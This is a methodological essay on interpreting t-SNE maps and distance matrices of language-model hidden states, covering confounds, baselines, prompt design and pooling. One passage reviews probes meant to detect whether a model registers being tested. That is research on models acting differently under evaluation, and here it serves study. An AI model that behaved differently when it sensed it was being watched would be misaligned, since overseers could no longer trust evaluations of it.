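# Using t-SNE and pairwise distance plots to claim category structure in hidden-state encodings: what they can and cannot show

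## What the plots are and what is claimed from them

A language model is a neural network that processes text by converting it into long lists of numbers. Researchers who want to know how a model represents different kinds of problem often record these lists, turn them into a picture and look for groups. Two common pictures are a coloured table of the distances between prompts and a scatter plot made with an algorithm called t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). If the algebra prompts sit in one patch of the scatter plot and the geometry prompts in another, the researcher may conclude that the model groups problems by category. That conclusion can mean several things, some easy to establish and one very hard, and researchers can rarely tell from the picture alone which of them is true.

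### From a prompt to a picture

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a sequence of blocks with two main components each. An attention component moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms each token's vector separately. Each component adds its output to the token's existing vector, so the vector is a running total that changes as it moves up the stack.

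The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In LLaMa-7B, one of the models that Ning and colleagues studied, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 blocks. A prompt of 40 tokens therefore leaves behind 1,280 hidden states, or about five million numbers, even if the researcher records only one vector per token per block. (Ning and colleagues recorded six.)

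To compare prompts, the researcher needs one vector for each, called the prompt's encoding. The researcher usually picks a layer and averages the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens, which is called mean pooling. A common alternative, last-token pooling, keeps only the final token's hidden state. Either way, the encoding has thousands of dimensions, so it can't be plotted directly.

A pairwise distance matrix shows the distances between encodings instead of their positions. For 300 prompts it has 300 rows and 300 columns, and the cell in row 5, column 80 holds the distance between the fifth encoding and the eightieth. This may be the straight-line distance or the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Software colours each cell by its value. Researchers usually sort the prompts by category first, so that if encodings from the same category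 are close together, squares of a distinct colour appear along the diagonal.

The t-SNE algorithm constructs the positions shown in its map. It identifies which encodings are near neighbours in the original space, then moves points around a plane until the neighbours there match as closely as it can get them. A setting called perplexity determines roughly how many neighbours count for each point. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) explains that methods of this family try to preserve nearest neighbours, whereas older methods such as metric multidimensional scaling try to preserve all distances. Standard t-SNE runs without the categories, which the researcher adds afterwards as colours.

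### The standard argument: RouteFinder

One example of the argument comes from *ROUTEFINDER* (Berto et al., 2024), which presents RouteFinder, a Transformer that handles delivery routes instead of text. A vehicle-routing problem consists of a depot, some customers and a fleet, and the task is to find the cheapest routes that serve every customer once. The problem has four optional constraints: vehicles need not return to the depot (open routes), routes have a maximum length, some customers send goods back, and customers accept service only within a time window. Each constraint can be on or off, which makes sixteen variants, and these are the categories. The tokens are the depot and the customers. RouteFinder represents each one as a vector of 128 numbers and passes the vectors through six layers.

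Berto and colleagues ran t-SNE on 100 instances of each variant, with 100 customers per instance, at a perplexity of 30, the default in their software. They do not say, when presenting the maps, how they turned the 101 vectors of an instance into one point. In the layer 1 map, the variants overlap heavily. By layer 6 there are distinct clusters, most clearly for some of the variants with several constraints.

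The RouteFinder paper infers from its maps that "the model progressively separates the problem variants with increasing depth". It says the early overlap suggests shared feature extraction, and it reads the late clusters as a sign that the model can capture intricate problem structure. It also compares RouteFinder's maps with those of two earlier routing models, MTPOMO and MVMoE, and takes RouteFinder's tighter and more numerous clusters as a strong indicator that the model can generalise.

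The figure supports only the narrower claim that, at this perplexity, instances of one variant end up next to each other more consistently in the layer 6 map than in the layer 1 map. The larger inferences are doubtful because RouteFinder receives the constraints as inputs. The depot's vector starts out with an open-route flag and a route limit, and the customers' vectors start out with time windows and return loads. Anyone could sort the instances perfectly by reading those inputs, without a network. Since each layer receives only the previous layer's output, the information that distinguishes the variants at layer 6 must already have passed through layer 1, and what changed with depth was how it was arranged.

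The comparison between models has a similar weakness. Berto and colleagues find the most striking difference in the maps of the time-window variants, where RouteFinder's instances split into those with and without open routes, while those of MTPOMO and MVMoE form a single sparse cluster. But they also report that the earlier models feed the open-route flag to the decoder, the later part of the network that builds the route step by step. The maps come from the encoder, which in those models never receives the flag and so can't separate instances by it. On 100-customer problems with both open routes and time windows, the two earlier models still find routes within 2.9% of the best-known cost, against 2.3% for RouteFinder, which would be hard to do if they ignored whether vehicles must return to the depot. The good evidence that RouteFinder generalises is in the paper's tables of route costs,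 which don't depend on the maps.

Work on language models takes the same step. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) applies t-SNE, at a perplexity of 3, to mean-pooled final-layer hidden states from three models of the GPT-2 family. The prompts cover sentiment classification, addition and question answering. The tasks overlap in the smallest model and separate better in the larger ones, and the paper treats even partial separation as evidence that models begin to form "task-aware abstractions" at small scale. But addition and sentiment prompts presumably also use different words, which could separate them without any abstraction. Separation also does not always increase with depth. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) compares versions of the same dataset in different languages and finds that hidden states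 cluster by language near the input and output but mix in the middle layers.

### Six claims

The phrase "the model groups problems by category" can refer to at least six claims, each with its own numerical meaning. In the table, a probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from encodings, and a centroid is the average of a category's encodings.

| | Claim | What it means numerically |
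|---|---|---|
| 1 | A classifier can predict the category from the encodings | A probe labels prompts it was not trained on correctly more often than chance, which is 1 in 16 for sixteen equal categories |
| 2 | Same-category encodings are closer on average | The mean distance over same-category pairs is smaller than the mean over mixed pairs |
| 3 | The encodings fall into separate groups even without labels | Encodings crowd into regions with few points between them, and an algorithm that never receives the labels finds groups that match the categories |
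| 4 | Some categories are nearer to each other than others | The centroids of A and B are closer than those of A and C, by more than a fresh sample of prompts would change |
| 5 | The categories share a centre | The category centroids lie no further apart than sampling error would put them if they were the same point |
| 6 | The model uses the category when it solves the problem | Altering the part of the hidden states that carries the category changes the answers, and does so more than an equally large random alteration |

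The two parts of Claim 3 can fail separately. Encodings may form clear groups that are unrelated to the researcher's labels. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) makes this distinction for cases where expected clusters are missing from a map: the projection may have lost them, or the labels may never have followed the structure of the data.

A t-SNE map is the wrong evidence for claim 4. *SCALEX* (2025), which applies t-SNE to the internal vectors of an image generator, proposes that distances between clusters give insight into which concepts the model represents as similar. De Bodt and colleagues warn that distances between clusters in such maps do not indicate distances in the original space. The claim may well be true of a given model, but the researcher has to test it with distances computed from the encodings.

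Claim 5 is that each category's centroid coincides with the common mean, the average of all the encodings. This says more than that a common mean exists, which is true of any set of encodings. Claim 5 also conflicts with claim 4, because if all the centroids are the same point, no two of them can be nearer to each other than any other two.

### Prediction without groups

A probe can succeed even when the encodings don't form clear clusters. Suppose that encodings have 1,000 dimensions and that there are two categories, A and B, with equal numbers of prompts. Within each category, every coordinate varies independently and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The categories differ in a single coordinate, which averages 0 for A and 2 for B. Someone who knows which coordinate it is can guess B when its value exceeds 1 and A otherwise, and will be right 84% of the time. Claim 1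 therefore holds, although a probe would need many prompts to find that coordinate among the thousand.

Pairwise distances barely separate the categories. Two prompts of the same category have an average squared distance of 2,000, because each of the 1,000 coordinates contributes 2. For two prompts of different categories, the shifted coordinate adds 2² = 4, for an average of 2,004. Taking square roots gives typical distances of 44.72 and 44.77. Individual distances scatter around these values with a standard deviation of about 1, some twenty times the gap between them. Claim 2 is therefore also true, but the difference is about a tenth of one per cent, too small to see in a distance matrix.

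Claim 3 is false. Two equal bell curves add up to a single peak when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, so even along the one coordinate that matters, the encodings are densest halfway between A and B. The two clouds overlap with no gap between them, so a t-SNE map would mix the colours.

If the shift is 6 instead of 2, the best guess is right 99.9% of the time and a histogram of that coordinate has two clearly separate humps. Typical distances are still close, at 44.72 within groups and 45.12 between them. Whether the two groups count as clusters depends on the definition. *A new model for natural groupings in high-dimensional data* (2019) counts a division as a clustering only if the scatter within the groups is smaller than the scatter between them. Here the scatter is 1,000 within groups and 9 between them, so the division does not qualify. The same paper constructs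 data that have no clusters in the full space but tend to split in two along a randomly chosen line, with different lines giving different splits. Two humps along one direction are therefore weak evidence that a model's encodings fall into categories.

### Why none of this establishes use

Claims 1 to 5 are about where encodings lie. A researcher checks them using only recorded vectors and a list of labels, so nothing the model does after the recorded layer affects the result. Two models could be identical up to layer 12 and differ from layer 13 on. In the first, layer 13 extracts the category, which then determines the solution method used in later layers. In the second, layer 13 removes all information about the category before later layers can use it. Both models would have the same distances, centroids, probe accuracy and map at layer 12, but only the first would use the category. No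 combination of the first five claims can therefore entail the sixth.

This problem occurs in real models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode, and that the probe may be detecting a correlate of the property instead. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this directly. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many separate features, and ranks the features by how much a probe relies on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of random features or features that mattered only to the probe, which indicates that much of what the probe read was a by-product.

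A network can also use a property that is not visible in a plot of its hidden states. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It got both right on every test case. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the vectors and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the main directions of variation showed clear clusters by the easy property and no obvious trace of the hard one. A researcher who coloured that plot by the hard property could wrongly conclude that the network did not compute it.

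Published readings often cross this line within a single sentence. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) finds smaller groups inside the t-SNE clusters for certain sentence patterns, and takes them to imply that BERT, an older language model, "learns a family-resemblance structure" like the one linguists attribute to speakers. The existence of the smaller groups falls under claim 3, but whether BERT uses them falls under claim 6, and testing that would require an intervention.

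### Exploring and confirming

De Bodt and colleagues place two-dimensional maps in exploratory data analysis, the statistician John Tukey's term for looking at data without a hypothesis, and compare them to microscopes. In one of their examples, a map of research abstracts exposed unexpected clusters of retracted papers. Confirmatory analysis tests an existing hypothesis. De Bodt and colleagues advise researchers always to test what a map suggests by independent means, to run confirmatory analysis on higher-dimensional data, and never to base a definitive statement about the data on the two-dimensional map.

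Researchers often use plots of hidden states as an informal test of whether categories are separate. They choose the categories before running the model, write prompts for each, and then check whether the colours form separate groups on the plot. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found the same practice in biology, chemistry, physics and business, where researchers used such plots as "an ad-hoc statistical test" of whether their data were separable. Comparing clusters was the most common way of reading the plots, in 46 of the 71 papers surveyed. In one frequent workflow, researchers first checked that known groups were separate on the plot, then relied on the same plot to suggest new relationships.

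As a test, though, a map has serious defects. It doesn't show how much separation chance would produce, and the researcher can change the layer, the pooling or the perplexity until the colours separate. A confirmatory test would first name one of the six claims and fix the layer, the pooling and the distance, then compute a number from the encodings themselves, using fresh prompts if a map suggested the idea. *Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (2026), a study of how models represent tables of data, reports clustering scores and triplet scores for each set of labels and bases its conclusions on them. It prints the t-SNE maps in an appendix and treats them "strictly as a qualitative check".

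## Choosing prompts so that category is not mixed up with length, wording or source

Encodings of a set of prompts can form clusters even if the model doesn't represent the prompts' categories. Suppose a researcher takes algebra problems from a school worksheet and geometry problems from olympiad papers. The algebra prompts are short, begin with "Solve for x" and have numerical answers. The geometry prompts are long, include several named points and require a proof. The two groups' encodings will very probably separate, but the cause could be the branch of mathematics, the length, the opening words or the kind of answer. A property that varies with the category is a confound, and is easiest to deal with before running the model.

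### How the sample makes the groups

Categories often come from different datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) includes a t-SNE map of hidden states from several tasks, most of which form distinct clusters. Biomedical questions and mathematics are clearly separated, while three sets of factual questions mix slightly. But each task is a separate dataset with its own phrasing and typical length, so the map can't show whether the model separates tasks or writing styles.

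Category can be mixed up with source even when a study pools many sources. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, graded 20,611 medical claims by the strength of the evidence behind them. Almost all the claims in the lowest grade came from a single database of trial reports, and those with strong grades came mainly from two other sources. A classifier could recover the grade from the hidden states of all 22 models tested, but the signal came largely from wording and did not carry over to other topics or grading systems. Only one source, a set of 122 claims from a US task force on preventive care, covered all four grades in one style. A small source like this is more useful for studying categories than thousands of prompts from sources that each supply one category.

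Unequal category sizes can also make a map look orderly when the encodings have no category structure. If 90 of 120 prompts are algebra, about three-quarters of any prompt's neighbours will be algebra by chance, and most of the map will be one colour.

Researchers can also predetermine the result by keeping only the categories that looked distinct in an earlier plot. Twenty categories give 4,845 possible sets of four, and some of those sets will look well separated even if most categories overlap. It is safer to take the categories from an outside scheme, such as a syllabus, or to use new prompts to test categories chosen from a plot.

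### Algebraic expressions that cluster by problem

*Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Solution Strategies* (Pradhan, Prihar and Ottmar, 2026) gives a clear example of encodings that follow the wording of a problem. The data come from an algebra game in which students use legal moves to turn a starting expression into a goal expression, for instance 11 + 55 + y + 89 + 45 into 100 + y + 100. The logs contain 70,257 distinct expressions (states) and 128,050 distinct moves between them (transitions) across 252 problems. The researchers encoded each state with versions of BERT trained on mathematical text. They encoded each transition by subtracting the encoding of the state before the move from the encoding of the state after it.

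They then ran t-SNE on the ten problems with the longest solutions, keeping only the ten most frequent types of move. The states formed well-separated clusters, one for each problem. The transitions showed no apparent clusters when coloured by problem, but recolouring the same map by type of move, such as addition or factorisation, showed clearer groups.

Pradhan and colleagues think the states cluster because of the surface form of the expressions. This is plausible because the states of one problem reuse the same numbers and letters. It also explains the effect of subtracting consecutive encodings. If the encoding of a state is h<sub>t</sub> = p + s<sub>t</sub>, where p is what all the states of a problem share and s<sub>t</sub> is the rest, then the transition is h<sub>t</sub> − h<sub>t−1</sub> = s<sub>t</sub> − s<sub>t−1</sub>, because p cancels.

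The third colouring is weaker evidence that the transitions encode the mathematical operation, because each type of move also changes the look of an expression in a typical way. Adding two numbers, for example, removes a term and a plus sign. The first map is the important one for anyone plotting categories of problem, because if each of the ten problems had stood for a different topic, the same picture would have looked like clustering by topic.

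### Length in the raw geometry

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) show that length can reverse a conclusion. They recorded hidden states at every tenth token while models worked through 500 problems each in competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold). The successive states trace a path, and they measured its directness, which is the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the length of the path.

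Longer paths are less direct simply because they have more steps. If every step has length 1 and a random direction, T steps make a path of length T that ends about √T from its start. Directness, which is that distance divided by the path length, is then about 1/√T, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Harder problems lead to longer solutions, so their paths would look less direct even if difficulty had no other effect.

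For six reasoning models on the programming problems, the median rank correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 in the raw data. Gjølbye and colleagues then fitted directness as a linear function of log solution length, separately for each model and layer, and correlated difficulty with the residuals. The median became +0.41, compared with −0.04 for models without reasoning training. The contrast was weaker in mathematics (+0.05 against −0.11) and almost absent in satisfiability (+0.26 against +0.24). A correlation therefore remains after correcting for length, with the opposite sign to the raw result, but it clearly distinguishes the reasoning models only in programming.

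The size of the remainder depends on the correction. Using one over the square root of length gave results close to those from using its logarithm (a rank correlation of 0.96 across models). Taking logarithms of both quantities gave unrelated results (−0.003), and comparing solutions within bands of similar length gave partly reversed ones (−0.62). The gap between reasoning and comparison models on programming appeared under all four methods, though its size varied.

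These measurements were made on text that the models generated, whose length the researchers could not set in advance. Length also matters when plotting prompts, partly because averaging over more tokens changes an encoding, but a researcher can match prompt lengths across categories beforehand and so doesn't have to choose a correction.

### Formatting

*Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a LessWrong post, describes three attempts to detect a model's way of reasoning from its internal measurements. The author told Llama 3.2 3B to write in one of five modes and trained a classifier to identify the mode from data such as output probabilities and attention patterns. In the second attempt, which used modes such as "structured" and "associative", the classifier was right 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But Claude Opus 4.6 was right 91%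 of the time from the finished text alone. The author concluded that formatting and surface structure accounted for most of the signal.

For the third attempt, the author made every mode produce plain paragraphs. Accuracy fell to about 70%, and a classifier that used only weighted word counts came within two points of that. In a further comparison on unseen topics, the internal measurements scored 78% and the word counts 14%. The 14% is hard to take at face value because it is below chance, and the reported 86-point gap between training and test accuracy implies a perfect score in training, so the method had probably overfitted the word counts. The better evidence concerns one mode, Socratic questioning, which the internal classifier identified about 65% of the time, compared with 45% for word counts and 28% for Claude. A commenter rightly objected that telling two kinds of prompt apart cannot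 by itself isolate a signal that is independent of meaning.

In a more controlled study, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish test questions from ordinary chat requests, as earlier researchers had done to find out whether models register that they are being tested. The probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chat requests as tests. When Devbunova rewrote chat requests in benchmark formats such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in formal academic prose had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout and not to tone.

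When Devbunova trained a new probe on both formats in both contexts, the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. However, the new probe may have learned to tell the sources apart, because every ordinary request still came from one collection of chats and every test question came from other datasets.

### A crossed design with 120 prompts

Every category should appear in every template, so that differences in wording are not mistaken for differences in category. For example, a study might use ten problems from each of four categories (algebra, geometry, probability and number theory) and three templates (a bare instruction, a short story and a multiple-choice question). Writing each of the 40 problems in all three templates gives 120 prompts. All the problems should come from one source, or each source should supply the same number of problems for every category. Language, notation and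 answer format should not vary with category either, so if the algebra prompts use typeset formulas, the geometry prompts should too.

Prompt lengths need to match across all twelve combinations of category and template. Devbunova's benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters and her chat prompts had a median of 113, so she divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bands and drew the same number of chat prompts from each. With only ten problems per category, a researcher can match lengths by hand, choosing problems and trimming the templates until every combination has a similar spread, say 60 to 80 tokens. Tokens are a better unit than characters because notation may split into more tokens than prose with the same number of characters.

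A researcher who has a language model write the variants should read them all. In Devbunova's rewritten prompts, the model had sometimes filled in an answer. Before she removed these answers, the probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests, so the answers had partly hidden the effect of format.

An example with invented numbers shows what crossing achieves. Suppose an encoding is the sum of a category part, a template part, a problem part and some leftover variation, all pointing in unrelated directions. A difference in category then adds C to the average squared distance between two prompts' encodings, a difference in template adds T, and a difference in problem adds P. The leftover variation always adds E. The table compares a model in which category matters most (C = 16, T = 4) with one in which template matters most (C = 4, T = 16). In both, P = 6 and E = 2.

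| Pair of prompts | Pairs | Squared distance | Category dominates | Template dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, different template | 120 | T + E | 6 | 18 |
| Same category and template, different problem | 540 | P + E | 8 | 8 |
| Same category, different template and problem | 1,080 | T + P + E | 12 | 24 |
| Different category, same template | 1,800 | C + P + E | 24 | 12 |
| Different category and template | 3,600 | C + T + P + E | 28 | 28 |

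If each category had its own template, only the second and last kinds of pair would exist. Both models would give distances of 8 within categories and 28 between categories, so no analysis of those distances could distinguish the models. The crossed design adds the other three kinds of pair, and the two models give different distances for each of these.

A t-SNE map with a perplexity suited to so few points should have four regions, each containing all three templates, if category dominates, or three regions, each containing all four categories, if template dominates. Twelve groups would mean that both matter, and forty groups of three would mean that the encodings depend mainly on the individual problem.

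In a distance matrix sorted by category and then by template, a strong category effect appears as four squares of 30 by 30 along the diagonal. A strong template effect appears as squares of 10 by 10 that repeat across the whole matrix, including the parts that compare different categories. Sorting the same matrix by template first would gather the 10 by 10 squares into three squares of 40 by 40.

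### Recolouring the same plot

Colouring a map by category shows how well the points fit one set of labels, so the researcher should also colour the same map by template, source, length and problem. This takes minutes and is often enough to show whether category is mixed up with one of them. If the clusters fit the source as well as they fit the category, the plot is not evidence for category in particular. If long and short prompts sit at opposite ends of each cluster, length is affecting the encodings even though it did not create the groups. De Bodt and colleagues list this kind of check among the uses of two-dimensional maps, which can reveal wrong labels, duplicated samples and batch effects (differences that come from how or when someone collected the data).

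Each recolouring should be reported with a number computed from the encodings. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), a study of how reasoning models represent visual puzzles, compares four sets of labels for the same encodings. For each set, it estimates the probability that a puzzle is closer to one with the same label than to one with a different label, where 0.5 means the label makes no difference. *Facts in Stats* (2025) similarly compares silhouette scores for the same hidden states grouped by the fact they carry and by the template around it. The states clustered more strongly by fact at every layer, and training on more varied templates weakened the clustering by template.

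*The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), a large crossed experiment, found the opposite balance. It used 30 logical argument structures, each written on 20 topics and in four languages. In Qwen3 0.6B, the average cosine similarity of the mean-pooled encodings was 0.85 for texts in the same language, 0.30 for texts on the same topic and 0.26 for texts with the same logic. If each argument structure had been written in a different language, the encodings would have formed clear clusters that appeared to reflect logic but were mostly due to language.

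When the researchers subtracted each step's encoding from the next, much as Pradhan and colleagues did, the order changed, with logic highest at 0.17, against 0.07 for topic and 0.08 for language. The researchers conclude that logical structure persists beneath the surface. Their design rules out topic and language as the explanation, but texts with the same logic may also share surface features, such as connectives like "if" and "therefore" at the same steps.

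### Baselines from word counts and untrained models

Crossing categories with templates cannot remove words that belong to a category. Geometry problems mention triangles in every template, and shared words bring encodings closer together throughout a model. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reused most of the original's words but meant something else. At every depth, models sometimes placed the distractor closer to the original than the paraphrase. These errors were less frequent in later layers but persisted even in models trained specifically to measure similarity of meaning.

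The researcher therefore needs to know how much of the plot's structure the wording alone would produce. The simplest check is to represent each prompt by its word counts, usually weighted so that words common to all prompts count for less (TF-IDF), and repeat the analysis with the same distance, settings and colours. If the word counts form the same groups, the plot is not evidence that the hidden states contain anything more abstract, although they may.

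Hidden states sometimes beat this baseline clearly. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether probes can identify the capabilities a request requires, using 220 requests with misleading surface cues. Probes on hidden states got all three parts of the label right for 60% of the requests, compared with 36–39% for classifiers based on words, word sequences or sentence embeddings. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compares mean-pooled hidden states with word counts for identifying reasoning operations. Hidden states did better overall in all three models, but word counts did slightly better on one measure for decomposition, an operation that models tend to express in stock phrases.

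Hidden states sometimes add little to what the prompt alone can predict. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that they improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by only 2.4 percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline, a gain within the noise. For predicting whether a model would refuse or make something up, the gain over TF-IDF was 7.4 points. Each set of categories needs its own baseline, because a result on one set is weak evidence about another.

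A second baseline uses the same network with random weights. This untrained model still turns prompts with similar tokens into similar vectors, even though it has learned no mathematics. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found signals above chance in three randomised models. It attributes them to similarity between the input embeddings (the vectors that tokens have before the first layer), which is preserved through the random layers.

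The effect can be large enough to undermine a result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment that used probes to predict from mean-pooled BERT encodings whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies with random weights. Later layers did show an upward trend relative to the random copies, so the experiment failed to show a benefit from training but did not rule one out.

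*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) includes two ways to randomise a model. Randomising all the weights shows which groups arise from token identity and the network's design. Keeping the trained input embeddings and randomising the rest shows what those embeddings add before any trained layer acts on them. The second is a harder and more informative test of a claim about categories of problem.

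### Why 40 paraphrases are one problem

Researchers who have few problems often ask a language model to rephrase them. If each category contains only one problem, the data cannot separate the effect of the category from that of the problem, however many paraphrases there are. For example, forty versions of one algebra question and forty of one geometry question will probably form two tight, distant clusters, but forty versions each of two different algebra questions might do the same.

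*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the standard correction for clustered samples to prompts that come from shared templates and paraphrase families. If n prompts come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between members of a family, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). For 40 paraphrases of one problem with ρ = 0.8, that is 40 / 32.2, or about 1.2. Writing 4,000 paraphrases would raise it only to 1.25, because averaging more paraphrases gives a more precise estimate for that one problem but no information about other problems in the category.

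Researchers who study people have long faced the same problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that few researchers would compare two conditions using five highly variable people in each, yet many do essentially that with the pictures or words they show. *Studying Individual Differences in Language Comprehension* describes how psycholinguists commonly analyse results by item as well as by person, so that their findings extend to sentences they did not test. Some work on language models now does something similar. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to it as one unit, and calculates that treating each row of data as independent would have inflated one sample size more than a hundredfold.

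The crossed design's 120 prompts come from 40 independent problems. With ρ = 0.8 and families of three, the effective sample size is about 46. The extra templates add little to that size, but they let the researcher separate template from category. All three versions of a problem must stay together when dividing prompts between training and testing a probe, or when shuffling category labels for a permutation test. Accidental near-duplicates, such as textbook exercises that differ only in their numbers, need the same treatment, and it is best to search for them before choosing the final set.

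## Turning each prompt into one vector

The rule for turning a prompt's hidden states into one encoding affects how far apart the encodings are, how tight the groups look, and how much prompt length matters.

### Four pooling rules

Let h<sub>t</sub> be the hidden state of token t at the chosen layer, in a prompt of T tokens. The researcher can use mean pooling over the whole prompt or last-token pooling. Other options are to average over only the question, leaving out the P tokens of instructions before it, or to let the model answer and average over the answer's G hidden states, g<sub>1</sub> to g<sub>G</sub>.

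| Pooling | Encoding | What it can capture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the prompt | (h<sub>1</sub> + … + h<sub>T</sub>) / T | Properties spread over many tokens | Dilutes anything found in only a few tokens, and includes instructions and formatting |
| Last token | h<sub>T</sub> | What the model has gathered to predict the next token | Depends on the final token itself and on the kind of answer expected |
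| Mean over the question | (h<sub>P+1</sub> + … + h<sub>T</sub>) / (T − P) | The question, in the context of the instructions before it | Leaves out anything the model works out after the question |
| Mean over the answer | (g<sub>1</sub> + … + g<sub>G</sub>) / G | How the model goes about solving the problem | Depends on the wording and length of the answer |

Most current language models are causal, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones. The state for "Find" is therefore the same in "Find the area of the triangle" and "Find the prime factors of 84". Only the last token's state can depend on the whole prompt, which is why last-token pooling is the most common choice for these models, according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025). But *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*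 (2026) points out that training prepares this state to predict the next token, not to summarise the text. If all prompts end with the same token, their last-token encodings are identical at the input layer, which is why *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) could not use its layer 0 readings.

Mean pooling gives extra influence to early tokens. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how much a change to input token i can alter an encoding, using a matrix A whose entry A<sub>j,i</sub> describes how much of token i reaches position j. For last-token pooling, the limit is proportional to A<sub>T,i</sub>, where T is the last position, and this entry can become very small in a deep model. For mean pooling, the limit is proportional to the average of A<sub>j,i</sub> over all positions j, and early tokens can reach more positions than late ones. Suppose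 each of 100 positions takes half its content from its own token and half from an even average over that token and all earlier ones. The entries for token 1 add up to about 3.1 and those for token 100 to about 0.5. A category word at the start of a template can therefore affect the encoding more than the same word at the end.

Probes show only small differences between the usual pooling rules. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules on three causal models by training probes to detect 17 properties of text, such as academic tone. The score was the probability that a probe ranked a random passage with the property above one without it. Mean pooling averaged 0.770 and last-token pooling 0.764, while the best rule reached 0.780. Using only the first token scored 0.502, no better than guessing, as expected because its state can't depend on the rest of the passage.

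The differences can be much larger when a method compares encodings directly. Ding and colleagues used encodings from Mistral-7B to search for documents relevant to scientific claims. Mean pooling scored 42.1 out of 100 and last-token pooling scored 0.35. The tasks differ, but the gap is probably larger partly because a probe can learn to ignore irrelevant directions, whereas a distance includes all of them. Distance matrices and t-SNE maps also rely on such distances, so two pooling rules with similar probe scores may still produce very different plots. Last-token pooling sometimes does better. *M3DR* (2025) found that it scored 49.3 and mean pooling 35.9 in a document-retrieval model built on Gemma 3.

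Averaging over the answer can show structure that is hard to find in the prompt. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They measured how well the similarities between its encodings matched those between the images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, and the average over the prompt scored 0.184. Wang and colleagues used the final layer by default and found that prompt encodings do better at intermediate layers, so the gap may be smaller there.

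Encoding the answers adds a confound to claims about problem categories. A model that answers a geometry question will write "angle" and "triangle" even if the question contains neither word, so the word-count baseline has to include the answers. Averaging over the question is better if the claim is about how the model represents a problem before solving it.

### How a shared prefix shrinks distances

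Suppose every prompt starts with the same P tokens of instructions. In a causal model, the hidden states of those tokens depend only on the instructions, so they are identical across prompts at every layer, apart from rounding errors. Let c be their average, u<sub>i</sub> the average over the remaining tokens of prompt i, and s the fraction of its tokens that belong to the prefix. The mean-pooled encoding is then

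e<sub>i</sub> = s c + (1 − s) u<sub>i</sub>

For two prompts of the same length, c cancels when one encoding is subtracted from the other:

e<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>j</sub> = (1 − s)(u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>)

With 160 tokens of instructions and 40 of question, s is 0.8 and every straight-line distance is a fifth of what it would be without the prefix. This shrinking doesn't change which encodings are closest to each other, but it means small distances are not evidence that the model treats the questions as similar.

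Cosine distances can shrink even more. If c, u<sub>i</sub> and u<sub>j</sub> all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the cosine distance between the two questions is 1 without the prefix and 1 − 0.64/0.68, or about 0.06, with it.

Differences in length are more serious because they can create groups. If two prompts have different prefix fractions but the same question average u, their encodings differ by

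e<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>j</sub> = (s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>)(c − u)

With the same 160-token prefix, a 40-token question has s = 0.8 and an 80-token question has s = 0.67. If c and u are 30 units apart, the two encodings are 4 units apart because of length alone. Two 40-token questions whose averages differ by 10 units would have encodings only 2 units apart. A category with longer questions could therefore form its own cluster even if its questions had the same average hidden state as questions in other categories.

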